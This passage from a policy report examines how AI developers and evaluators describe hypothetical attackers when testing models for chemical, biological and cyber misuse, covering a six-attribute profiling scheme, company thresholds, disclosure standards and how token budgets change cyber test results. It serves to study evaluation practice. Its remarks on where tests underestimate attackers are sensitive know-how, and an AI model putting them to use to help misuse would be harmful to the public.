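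These records are good evidence that terrorist attacks are often cheap, but weaker evidence about financial capacity, which Zhang defines as the money available to an attacker. A plot that cost $5,000 may have had a wealthy backer who saw no need to spend more. The largest group of cases is also conventional terrorism in one region, so it may be a poor guide to people who would use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Zhang calls F5 preliminary because so few expensive operations are on record.

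The time tiers come from two sources. For physical attacks, Zhang used the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable timing information. Of those, about 5% involved less than a day of planning, a fifth took no more than ten days, and nearly all took no more than three years. Zhang reports that the middle half took between 20 and about 95 days, but the quartiles he lists would put it between about 20 and 285 days. The second range would make long preparation much more common, which matters for T4 and T5.

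For cyberattacks, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant on "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone notices. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of intrusions lasted up to a week, and about 12% lasted more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that these figures cover activity after a break-in, while his other source covers preparation before an attack. Dwell time also depends on how quickly the defender notices the intruder, so a spy who planned to stay for a year but was caught on the third day is recorded as a three-day intrusion.

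The boundaries are best understood as convenient round numbers that are plausible given the data. They are roughly good enough for making testers write down a time limit and a budget, but would need much better support if anyone used them to estimate how many attackers fall into each tier.

### From a profile to a test

Zhang wants evaluators to fill in a profile before they design the test, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. He gives one piece of advice for each attribute. Elicitation should match the attacker's AI skills, so testers might use only prompts for an S1 attacker but also retrain the model for an S4 one. Testers should explain how the software and equipment they provide correspond to an infrastructure tier. To represent a well-organised attacker, several people could divide the work over multiple sessions.

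The most unusual advice is that if the attacker already knows how to do part of a task, testers can supply hints for that part, so that a model doesn't fail the whole task at a step where the attacker wouldn't need its help. This makes the test match the profile more closely, but only if the testers judge the attacker's domain knowledge correctly, since hints that are too generous would give the attacker knowledge the profile doesn't include.

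Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could generate more text per attempt. A test with a small computing budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model. He also recommends letting participants become familiar with the test environment first, because a real attacker with months to prepare wouldn't spend the first hours learning where everything is.

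Two hypothetical profiles illustrate the scheme. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher, coded [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone with less than $1,000, can use a shared university laboratory, and is prepared to spend one to six months. The second is a criminal group of five, coded [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The group is more skilled with AI and has between $50,000 and $1 million, but it knows little about its targets and wants results within a week.

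To represent the researcher, Zhang suggests recruiting people with expertise, such as PhD-level or postdoctoral scientists, because second-year undergraduates would be poor stand-ins. A quiz on basic facts would be a poor task, since this attacker already knows them. He recommends testing whether the model helps as a collaborator, using tasks in which it has to plan and organise work over many steps. He doesn't specify a session length, but a horizon of one to six months is hard to represent in a single afternoon.

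The criminal group calls for almost the opposite. Its main weakness is a lack of knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and reduces the expertise an attack requires. Questions that test the model's knowledge are useful for this. He suggests several continuous sessions, to reflect a group that coordinates its work but has little time. He doesn't say whom to recruit. The codes suggest a small team whose members are comfortable building software around AI models but have only a basic understanding of the kind of attack in the test.

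A company that described both attackers as "moderately capable" might give them the same test. RAND's scale has a similar problem, because neither attacker fits neatly into one level. The researcher's budget fits OC1, but several months of work fits OC3. The criminal group's money and staff fit OC3, but its time limit is closer to OC1. Choosing one level for either attacker would hide differences that affect what a model could add.

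### Problems with the scheme

The descriptions in the two examples don't fully match their codes. Zhang says the researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer services, which is S1, but codes them as S2, which is for someone who runs their own models. He describes the criminal group's AI skills as intermediate, which is his name for S2, but codes them as S3. He also codes the group as I3, which is for attackers who own and control their infrastructure, although the group rents its infrastructure. Each mismatch is only one tier, but the difference between S1 and S2 could determine whether testers give participants a chatbot or a model with its safeguards removed.

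If the scheme's inventor can place the same attacker in two tiers, other evaluators probably will too. Zhang doesn't report checking whether several people given the same written description choose the same codes. He assessed the taxonomy against published criteria for good taxonomies, such as being concise and having tiers that don't overlap, and judged that it met them. But at least one pair of tiers does overlap, since a cluster of four people could be C1 or C2.

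Zhang suggests tests for the two profiles but reports no results from them, nor any trial of the scheme in an actual evaluation. It is reasonable to expect PhD-level scientists and undergraduates to gain different amounts from a model. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme's finer distinctions, such as the one between P3 and P4, change a result enough to justify the cost of recruiting for them.

The scheme is also hard to cover fully. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four allow 12,500 different profiles, and a developer could realistically test only a few of them. Many combinations are implausible, such as an attacker with large private facilities and less than $1,000. Zhang also allows ranges, so a profile coded T1 to T3 covers anyone with up to a month. But a range brings back some of the vagueness that the codes were meant to remove. Testers still have to decide whether to give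 the attacker a day or a month, though the scheme makes that choice visible.

A less obvious weakness is that Zhang defines domain knowledge as what the attacker knows without AI, but his definition of technical sophistication, or skill with AI systems, doesn't exclude AI's help. A model that can write and run software may be able to build an S3 attacker's workflows for a person who only types requests, so the attacker's tier would depend partly on the model under test. Evaluators who fix the tier beforehand and restrict participants to S1 methods might miss some of the uplift they want to measure.

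The scheme is useful even if not all of these problems are solved. Its six blank fields make omissions easy to notice, and a tester who has to enter a time limit must choose it deliberately rather than by habit. The fields help in this way even if the tier boundaries are inaccurate, but comparing results between developers requires evaluators to apply the tiers consistently, as would the outside audits that Zhang proposes.

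### Goals and intent

Zhang's codes cover attackers' capabilities but not their motives. He deliberately limited the attributes to capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI. His descriptions do mention motives, such as the researcher's ideological commitment and the criminals' desire for money. But all six codes could stay the same if the researcher's goal changed from killing many people to causing a public scare. The test would have to change, because a scare might succeed at a much earlier point than an attack meant to kill.

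Motives also affect the codes indirectly. The criminal group has a one-week horizon because it wants to be paid quickly, not because its members couldn't work longer. They might continue for months for a larger payout, so the group's time code reflects a preference as well as a capacity.

Some older schemes rate intent directly. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, revised in 2012) has separate five-level scales for an attacker's capability, intent and targeting (how specifically the attacker has chosen the organisation). At the lowest level of intent, the attacker wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and doesn't care who notices. At the second-highest, the attacker wants to undermine critical parts of the organisation's work, or to be able to do so later, and takes great care to stay hidden. At the highest, the attacker may want to destroy a core function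 and worries about exposure only if it would interfere with the plan. Organisations use the three ratings to estimate how likely an attack is to begin, so a company may worry more about a modestly capable attacker who is fixated on it than about a highly capable one with no interest in it.

The NIST intent scale combines how much damage an attacker wants with how much the attacker fears discovery. An extremist who wants mass casualties and doesn't mind being caught fits the highest level for damage but the lowest for fear of discovery. The targeting scale is also hard to apply before a model's release, because users could turn the model against anyone and the developer isn't protecting one particular organisation.

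The other schemes deal with intent in different ways. STIX has fields for an actor's goals and motivation, and OASIS has set up a committee that plans to add further vocabularies for motivation, according to OASIS's *Threat Actor Context (TAC) Technical Committee*. The design basis threat assumes an extremely determined attacker. For RAND's feasibility ratings, experts considered both whether an attacker could carry out a method of theft and whether the attacker would, given the cost and risk. A low rating can therefore mean that the attacker is unable or unwilling to use the method, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. If a model made the method cheaper or safer, an unwilling attacker might become willing without gaining any skill.

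Testers have good reasons to leave intent out of a capability test. They can't observe the intentions of people who haven't acted yet, and those intentions can change faster than skills or equipment. The same advice is also as useful to a criminal as to a spy if both need to complete the same step. Leaving out intent therefore does little harm when measuring uplift on a given task, provided the testers say which goal the task represents and what would count as success.

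Leaving out intent matters much more when estimating risk. A developer can't work out from such a profile how many people would try an attack, how often they would try or what would deter them. Many graduate students could match the researcher's profile on all six attributes, but almost none of them want to hurt anyone.

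## Which attackers company policies and test reports describe

Developers have to decide which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop, and most large developers have written down at least part of their answer. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frontier safety policies, using the versions in force on 21 April 2026. He found no descriptions of attackers for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia. The six policies below give a fair idea of the range among the other nine.

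| Developer and date of policy | Attackers for CBRN weapons | Attackers for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None described |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background; experts | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
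| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, April 2026 | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors; small cells; groups with extensive resources | None described, but a comparison with what expert teams could do in a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors, for example with a science or engineering education; experts with PhD-level education | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
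| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert or expert | Someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing; experts |

Companies label the same attacker differently. Anthropic would say that someone with a biology degree and no further training has a basic technical background, OpenAI would probably call this person a novice, and Microsoft would call them medium-skilled. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that is also in Zhang's survey, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience, which is a lower level of expertise than any of these. If OpenAI reported that a model gave novices no meaningful help, and Microsoft reported the same for medium-skilled actors, Microsoft's finding would sound stronger even though both companies might be describing people with the same training.

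Meta separates skill from resources and individuals from groups, which is more than most developers do. But it doesn't quantify the terms that Zhang quotes, so "a group with extensive resources" could mean a rich cult or a government.

Google DeepMind also uses its description of attackers to decide how well to protect a model from theft. It reasons that the people likely to gain the most CBRN uplift have low to medium resources, and that such people are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3. The profile is useful here because the company can use it to explain why it chose one level of security over another. But this reasoning holds only if whoever steals the model also uses it, and a crime syndicate could steal a model and sell it to somebody much less capable.

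Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote the most detailed description. Magic asks whether an attacker with undergraduate-level skills and $1 million to spend on computing would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could turn most of the description into a test, since it says roughly whom to recruit, how long they should have and how much computing they could use. The attacker is an odd combination of a student's skills and the budget of RAND's crime syndicate. Magic may have chosen this on purpose, since it isolates the case where a model makes up for missing skill and money is no obstacle. If computing gets cheaper, however, $1 million will buy more attempts every year, so the attacker will grow stronger even if the policy stays the same.

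Several developers also promise realistic tests. Microsoft says that testers should extrapolate from the resources they use for elicitation to those available to attackers. OpenAI wants to approximate the high end of the elicitation it expects from people trying to misuse a model. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Zhang objects that nobody outside the company can check such a promise unless the policy states who the attackers are. The objection is fair, although it applies less to OpenAI, because testers who aim for the high end at least know to err toward stronger elicitation.

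### Cyber thresholds often describe the target

Anthropic describes CBRN attackers in some detail but does not describe cyber attackers at all. Other developers also say less about the attacker in their cyber thresholds, and a comparison published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, helps explain why. Two kinds of cyber threshold are common among its members. One concerns help that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other concerns a model that can carry out a whole attack without a human.

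A threshold for autonomous attacks has no obvious place for an attacker's skill, so developers describe the target instead. OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets". In the Forum's comparison, Meta's lowest cyber threshold is the automated compromise of a company network that follows best practice, such as installing all updates. These descriptions are also vague. The Forum finds limited consensus about what counts as best practice in security, and two testers could easily build "hardened" networks of very different difficulty.

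Microsoft defines its levels by both the attacker's skill and what the model helps them do. At Medium, a model helps a low-skilled actor with simple phishing and similar tricks. At High, it meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled actor carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. At Critical, it either helps a low-skilled actor find and exploit major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets. A low-skilled actor appears at both Medium and Critical, and for that actor the level depends on what they could do with the model's help.

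The second half of Microsoft's Critical level is unusual. According to the Forum, most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these groups may be able to do the greatest harm. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The norms argument seems weak for criminal groups, and it is hard to test for states.

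Almost all the thresholds in the Forum's comparison concern uplift, and several require it to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum points out that developers have no agreed definition of "significant". A developer could describe its attacker perfectly and still have to judge whether a given amount of help meets the threshold.

### Help for beginners and help for experts

The choice of attacker affects which model capabilities matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes between lowering barriers for less expert actors and raising the ceiling for sophisticated ones. A model can lower barriers without advancing biology if it helps people use what already exists, for example by explaining a specialised tool or interpreting its output. To raise the ceiling, it must contribute something that experts can't easily get elsewhere.

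Anthropic has a threshold for each effect, called CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page in an independent online summary of one of the company's test reports, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and in April 2026 Anthropic's example of the attacker was a moderately resourced team with expert backing.

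CB-1 and CB-2 need different tests. For CB-1, testers can run an uplift trial with people who have basic training. Accurate answers about established science count as evidence because CB-1 attackers lack that knowledge. The same answers provide almost no evidence for CB-2, since an expert team would already know them. For CB-2, testers have to find out whether the model can do the work of a specialist the team can't hire. Beginners can't help with that, few people are qualified to judge the results, and new problems have no known answers to check against.

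Anthropic's test report for Claude Mythos Preview groups the automated biology tests by threshold, with several for CB-1 and only one for CB-2. Anthropic also used expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, highlights the dependence on human-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, about three months before that model's release.

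Evidence about one kind of attacker can also be used to support a conclusion about the other. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, partly because it could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. The inference from experts to beginners is plausible but may not hold, because an expert can tell which parts of an answer are wrong and discard them, while a person with an undergraduate degree may follow the whole answer and fail.

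OpenAI has also acted on its High capability threshold, where its policy refers to novices and not yet to experts, who appear only at the level above. In July 2025, the *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat that product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated additional safeguards.

### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

According to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's older policy defined its safety level ASL-4 partly by a model's ability to raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. The post points out that a model could therefore help a state a great deal and remain below ASL-4, as long as the programme didn't reach the first tier. In November 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the corresponding threshold.

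Three months later, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist moderately resourced state programmes. The statement appeared in the model's system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Zhang quotes the company's warning that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

It is particularly hard to rule out that a model would help a state programme, because testers can't recruit the programme's scientists and don't know which problems they are stuck on. Expert red-teamers who worked with Opus 4.6 tended to see it as a force multiplier for research, but not as a source of truly novel insights. That limit might be less reassuring for a state programme than for a beginner, because a state already has people who can supply the insights and may want a tool that speeds up the rest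 of their work.

Anthropic changed its policy in the same month. According to *Section 2* of the same online summary, version 3.0 puts less emphasis on whether tests rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company also began publishing regular risk reports that cover all its models.

Anthropic changed its description of the attacker soon afterwards. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' policies, records the new wording from the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8. CB-2 previously covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now concerns whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for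 novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

The new wording could be more than a clarification, because a model might meet the old description but not the new one. Suppose a model saves a team of trained biologists a year of work but makes mistakes that a world-leading specialist would not. It has certainly assisted an expert-backed team, but it hasn't replaced the specialist. The new wording describes the missing resource and includes almost nothing about the attacker.

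A similar case arose within weeks. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It described the judgment as much less clear than for previous models. The new wording can reasonably be defended because any good research tool assists experts to some degree, so a threshold based on assistance alone would be very easy to cross. Still, the February judgment and the later ones were about somewhat different questions, which matters when comparing them.

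By September, Anthropic was explaining the two thresholds more plainly. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is the CB-1 threshold. It also judged that the model could not functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty".

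Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also concluded that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Anthropic's argument that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities therefore rests on its weaknesses, and very little on what attackers lack. The next model may not share those weaknesses, so Anthropic has to make the argument again for each model.

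In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Checking applicants should keep out most of the people whom CB-1 describes, but it is a weaker barrier against someone like the radicalised researcher in Zhang's example, who works at a legitimate institution and might have access through it.

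*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of risk with Mythos 5, even though it judged that the model had crossed only CB-1. Many real decisions therefore fall in a grey area below the higher threshold. The post suggests keeping both thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would describe current practice more accurately, but developers would have to define more thresholds when they have already struggled to define two.

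### What official and industry guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is voluntary and lets developers decide how to describe an attacker. A developer could follow the guidance by writing either a detailed profile or a sentence about "malicious actors".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to matching the elicitation that misuse actors could realistically achieve, where such actors are part of the risk, and to specifying which threat actors their security measures should stop. Developers can't match an attacker's elicitation without deciding who the attacker is, so some kind of profile is hard to avoid, but the code doesn't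 supply a common scale for writing one.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice on cyber risk is the most explicit about assumptions. The Forum recommends that developers state which tools, skills and resources a successful attack would require, and how capable the different attackers are, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups. Each scenario should also identify the attacker, techniques, stages of the attack and estimated damage. The Forum recommends revising all of this as evidence of real misuse comes in, and suggests that developers consider linking each scenario to particular tests.

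That last suggestion is softer than the others but may be the most useful. A company can write a careful scenario about a novice and then run a benchmark that involves no novice. Unless it explains how the two are connected, a reader can't tell whether the scenario influenced the test.

The Forum's members are the companies whose thresholds it found inadequate. It warns that so much subjective judgment may make it harder to compare organisations. It suggests working towards a consensus but does not offer its own definition.

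### What test reports should disclose

A policy describes the attacker in advance, and a test report should state which attacker the test actually represented. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a weak test can satisfy it if the developer describes the weaknesses clearly.

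Several items concern the attacker. Developers should explain which threat model a test is relevant to and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They should describe how they elicited the model's performance and which safeguards were active. If they compare the model with people, they should say who the people were, how they recruited them, how they got them to perform well, and how the people's test differed from the model's. If they don't, they should explain why and offer another comparison.

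STREAM's items about people matter because model reports have included claims such as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. A benchmark that compares a model with virologists is informative about the model, but if the threshold concerns graduates with basic training, the reader also needs some argument about what a graduate could do with a virologist's answers. STREAM would reveal this mismatch between the benchmark and the threshold, though it doesn't require developers to fix it.

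STREAM's summary checklist has no separate question about the attacker's money, time or equipment. It covers them only if the developer includes them in the threat model. A report could therefore do well on the checklist without making clear whether the attacker has a weekend or a year to work.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports available, all from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the other two lacked, which suggests that the companies could disclose more without new research by adopting each other's reporting practices.

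RAND's guidance covers a newer kind of test, in which an AI agent carries out a multi-step scientific task. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) use their own evaluations to show how choices about defining, designing, running, scoring and documenting a test affect what its results imply about risk. They warn that these choices are often implicit or poorly documented. Zhang's warning about small differences between participants comes from this work.

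The attacker's expertise is harder to report when an AI agent does most of the work. In a trial with people, a developer can list the participants' degrees. With an agent, the result also depends on the expertise of whoever wrote the instructions, chose the tools and decided when the agent had gone wrong. If a PhD biologist set up the task, the result could reflect a good deal of human skill even if the report mentions no human participants.

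### Registering the attacker in advance

Zhang wants to make disclosure systematic. In their safety policies, developers would describe the attackers they worry about, using all six of his attributes. Each system card would then explain how the tests addressed each attribute. An independent body would check both documents and enter the profiles and results in a public registry, arranged so that readers could see which kinds of attacker no test had covered.

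The registry would record when a developer submitted a profile, before the results were known. Economists register randomised trials in a similar way so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. If a model helped PhD scientists but not undergraduates, a developer might likewise be tempted to decide after the fact that undergraduates had been the relevant attackers. With a registered profile, readers would notice the switch.

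Zhang bases the checks on ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. Its auditors review a company's documents first and then how the company actually works. In Zhang's version, an auditor would review a policy whenever its description of attackers changed, and the tests whenever the developer released a frontier model. He argues that the scheme would fit into documents that companies already produce and that laws in California, New York and the EU increasingly require.

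He supports the case for a common scale with an example from finance. Six major agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and the correlations between their ratings range from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies assess account for 38% of the disagreement. This is a fair reason for evaluators to agree on which attributes to assess, but it also implies that doing so would leave most of the disagreement in place, because they would still measure the same attributes differently.

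One objection is that the registry could help attackers. If an entry showed that a model gave the most help to small teams with laboratory access, at a particular stage of the work, such teams would know where to use it. Zhang would redact sensitive information, though he doesn't say who would decide what is sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues address the problem in more detail. They propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they learn that somebody outside the company has seen the evidence. Withholding details also makes results harder to compare, since those details may explain why two results differ.

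Lack of time is a more serious problem. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure, and frequent model releases have not left much time for more work. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic published judgments about chemical and biological weapons for at least six models. These included the four Mythos and Opus models already described, Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic assessed as giving limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, and Claude Opus 5, which it decided to treat as CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks apart, so no trial completed between those two releases could have given participants the one to six months that Zhang's radicalised researcher has.

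Developers can save effort by testing one model thoroughly and comparing later ones with it, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. An audit for every release might then mostly involve checking that the comparison was sound. This works while the models are similar, but it works poorly when a new model is much better, which is when the audit would matter most.

The remaining objection is that a profile such as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] looks more precise than it is, because the evidence behind some of the tiers is thin. An auditor could confirm that a developer tested the attacker it had registered, but that wouldn't establish that the attacker was the right one or that the participants really represented it. The ISO comparison has the same limit, because a quality management certificate shows that a company follows its procedures but doesn't guarantee a good product. Many readers would find a plain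 account of who took part, how long they had and what they could use more useful than the code.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a less ambitious project, a working group to compare how organisations test for biological misuse. According to NTI's *Project Overview Bio Evals WG* (2026), the group will draft voluntary guidance and reporting conventions but will not conduct or certify evaluations of individual models. This avoids most of the cost of Zhang's scheme but lacks the outside check that is the scheme's main attraction.

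Any voluntary scheme is likely to attract the companies that already disclose the most. Zhang observes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not described publicly which attackers they consider. These developers can't withdraw a model or monitor its use after release, so they depend more than anyone else on choosing the right attacker beforehand.

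## Tests that assume no particular attacker

Many of the tests behind a developer's decisions don't involve an attacker, even if its policy describes one in some detail. The scores show what a model could contribute to an attack. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for building such tests, points out that actual harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filters on its output.

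### How the tests work

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format that comes from human hacking competitions. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to find it. Software can score the result immediately by checking whether the model found the flag.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks require ten years or more. AISI reports that models first completed expert-level tasks in 2025. The grades measure difficulty and don't show who would gain from using a model.

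Evaluators use such tests mainly because they are cheap and easy to repeat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the same 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. A similar comparison with human participants would take far longer.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give another reason in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. An attacker with technical skills could build an agent, a model connected to tools that works through a task by itself. The agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model, so a trial in which people only chat could miss the larger danger.

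Some tests are so general that their tasks aren't harmful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, under which the company first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of abilities such as mathematical reasoning. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70%. Microsoft assesses chemical, biological and cyber capabilities in more depth later, when its descriptions of attackers become relevant. This is a sensible screen because it costs little and doesn't depend on guessing the attacker correctly.

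### The inability argument

Developers have often used low scores to argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Specialists call this an inability argument. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To be of serious help in causing the harm, the model would have to be able to do certain tasks.
2. The testers got at least as much out of the model as any attacker could.
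3. The testers could not get the model to do the tasks.
4. Therefore, no attacker could get serious help from the model.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind typically runs dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the abilities misuse would require, and therefore needs no special safeguards. The simplest version of this argument, which the paper calls naive, is that if DeepMind's own staff can't cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, outsiders won't be able to cause the real thing. The paper adds that an outsider may put in much more effort than the staff did.

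The argument is appealing because testers don't have to know who the attackers are, provided the attackers are weaker than the testers. If a strong team makes one attempt and fails, any weaker attacker, whether an amateur or a criminal group, should fail too.

Goemans and colleagues present the argument as a safety case, a structured format that nuclear plants and railways use to justify their safety. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into parts that test results can support. They also recommend starting with the "easiest" attacks, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. Their example is a person without security training who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the model can't raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

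That last step is plausible but not certain, because code that looks promising but doesn't work could be useless to a beginner and still save an expert several days of work.

The template also shows that the argument still relies on some assumptions about attackers. Somebody has to decide which attacks count as easy, and how well a beginner or an apprentice would do on the tasks without the model. Similarly, *Safety Cases* (2024) says a developer would have to identify real attackers and assess their resources and motivation before arguing that a red team is as good as they are. Even if a test doesn't specify an attacker, anybody who concludes from it that a model is safe is making a claim about how strong the attackers are.

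### How hard the testers try

Shah and colleagues admit that there is no clear point at which testers have tried hard enough, because improvement is always possible. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of staff time. They cite Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 improved performance on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools. Anyone who had relied on the earlier scores would have underestimated what was possible. Lukošiūtė similarly argues in the working notes *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance* that claims about what a model can't do are only as reliable as the simulations behind them.

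Computing is the easiest part of this effort to measure. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, the limit rarely mattered, because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported findings, made with the security company Irregular, that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

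AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

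Raising the token limit helps much more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 10 million tokens on a set of medical conversations, instead of the usual 16,000, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

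How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts may depend on whether they can check the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by about 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it didn't. A hacker can often see whether an attack worked, whereas a person attempting unfamiliar laboratory work may not know for weeks.

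McFadyen and colleagues write that large token budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while small ones indicate what people with fewer resources could do. But at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Even RAND's lowest level of attacker, with up to $1,000, could pay for about 100 average runs. A test that stops at 2.5 million tokens therefore may not represent any attacker who is serious about the task.

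Testers are more constrained than the attacker because they need repeated runs to get reliable scores, while an attacker may need only one success. At $10 a run, giving ten models five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $35,000. A large developer can afford that, but a small outside evaluator might have to lower the limit.

Testers can't obtain everything a strong attacker has. Goemans and colleagues note that a state may hold a private collection of software weaknesses and could use it to train a model further, so they suggest setting cautious thresholds. *Safety Cases* proposes a "margin of safety", which testers can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails at easier versions of the dangerous task. A margin makes the conclusion less sensitive to how hard the testers tried, but it has to be wide, because raising AISI's budget increased the length of the tasks that models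 could manage about sevenfold.

### What people contribute

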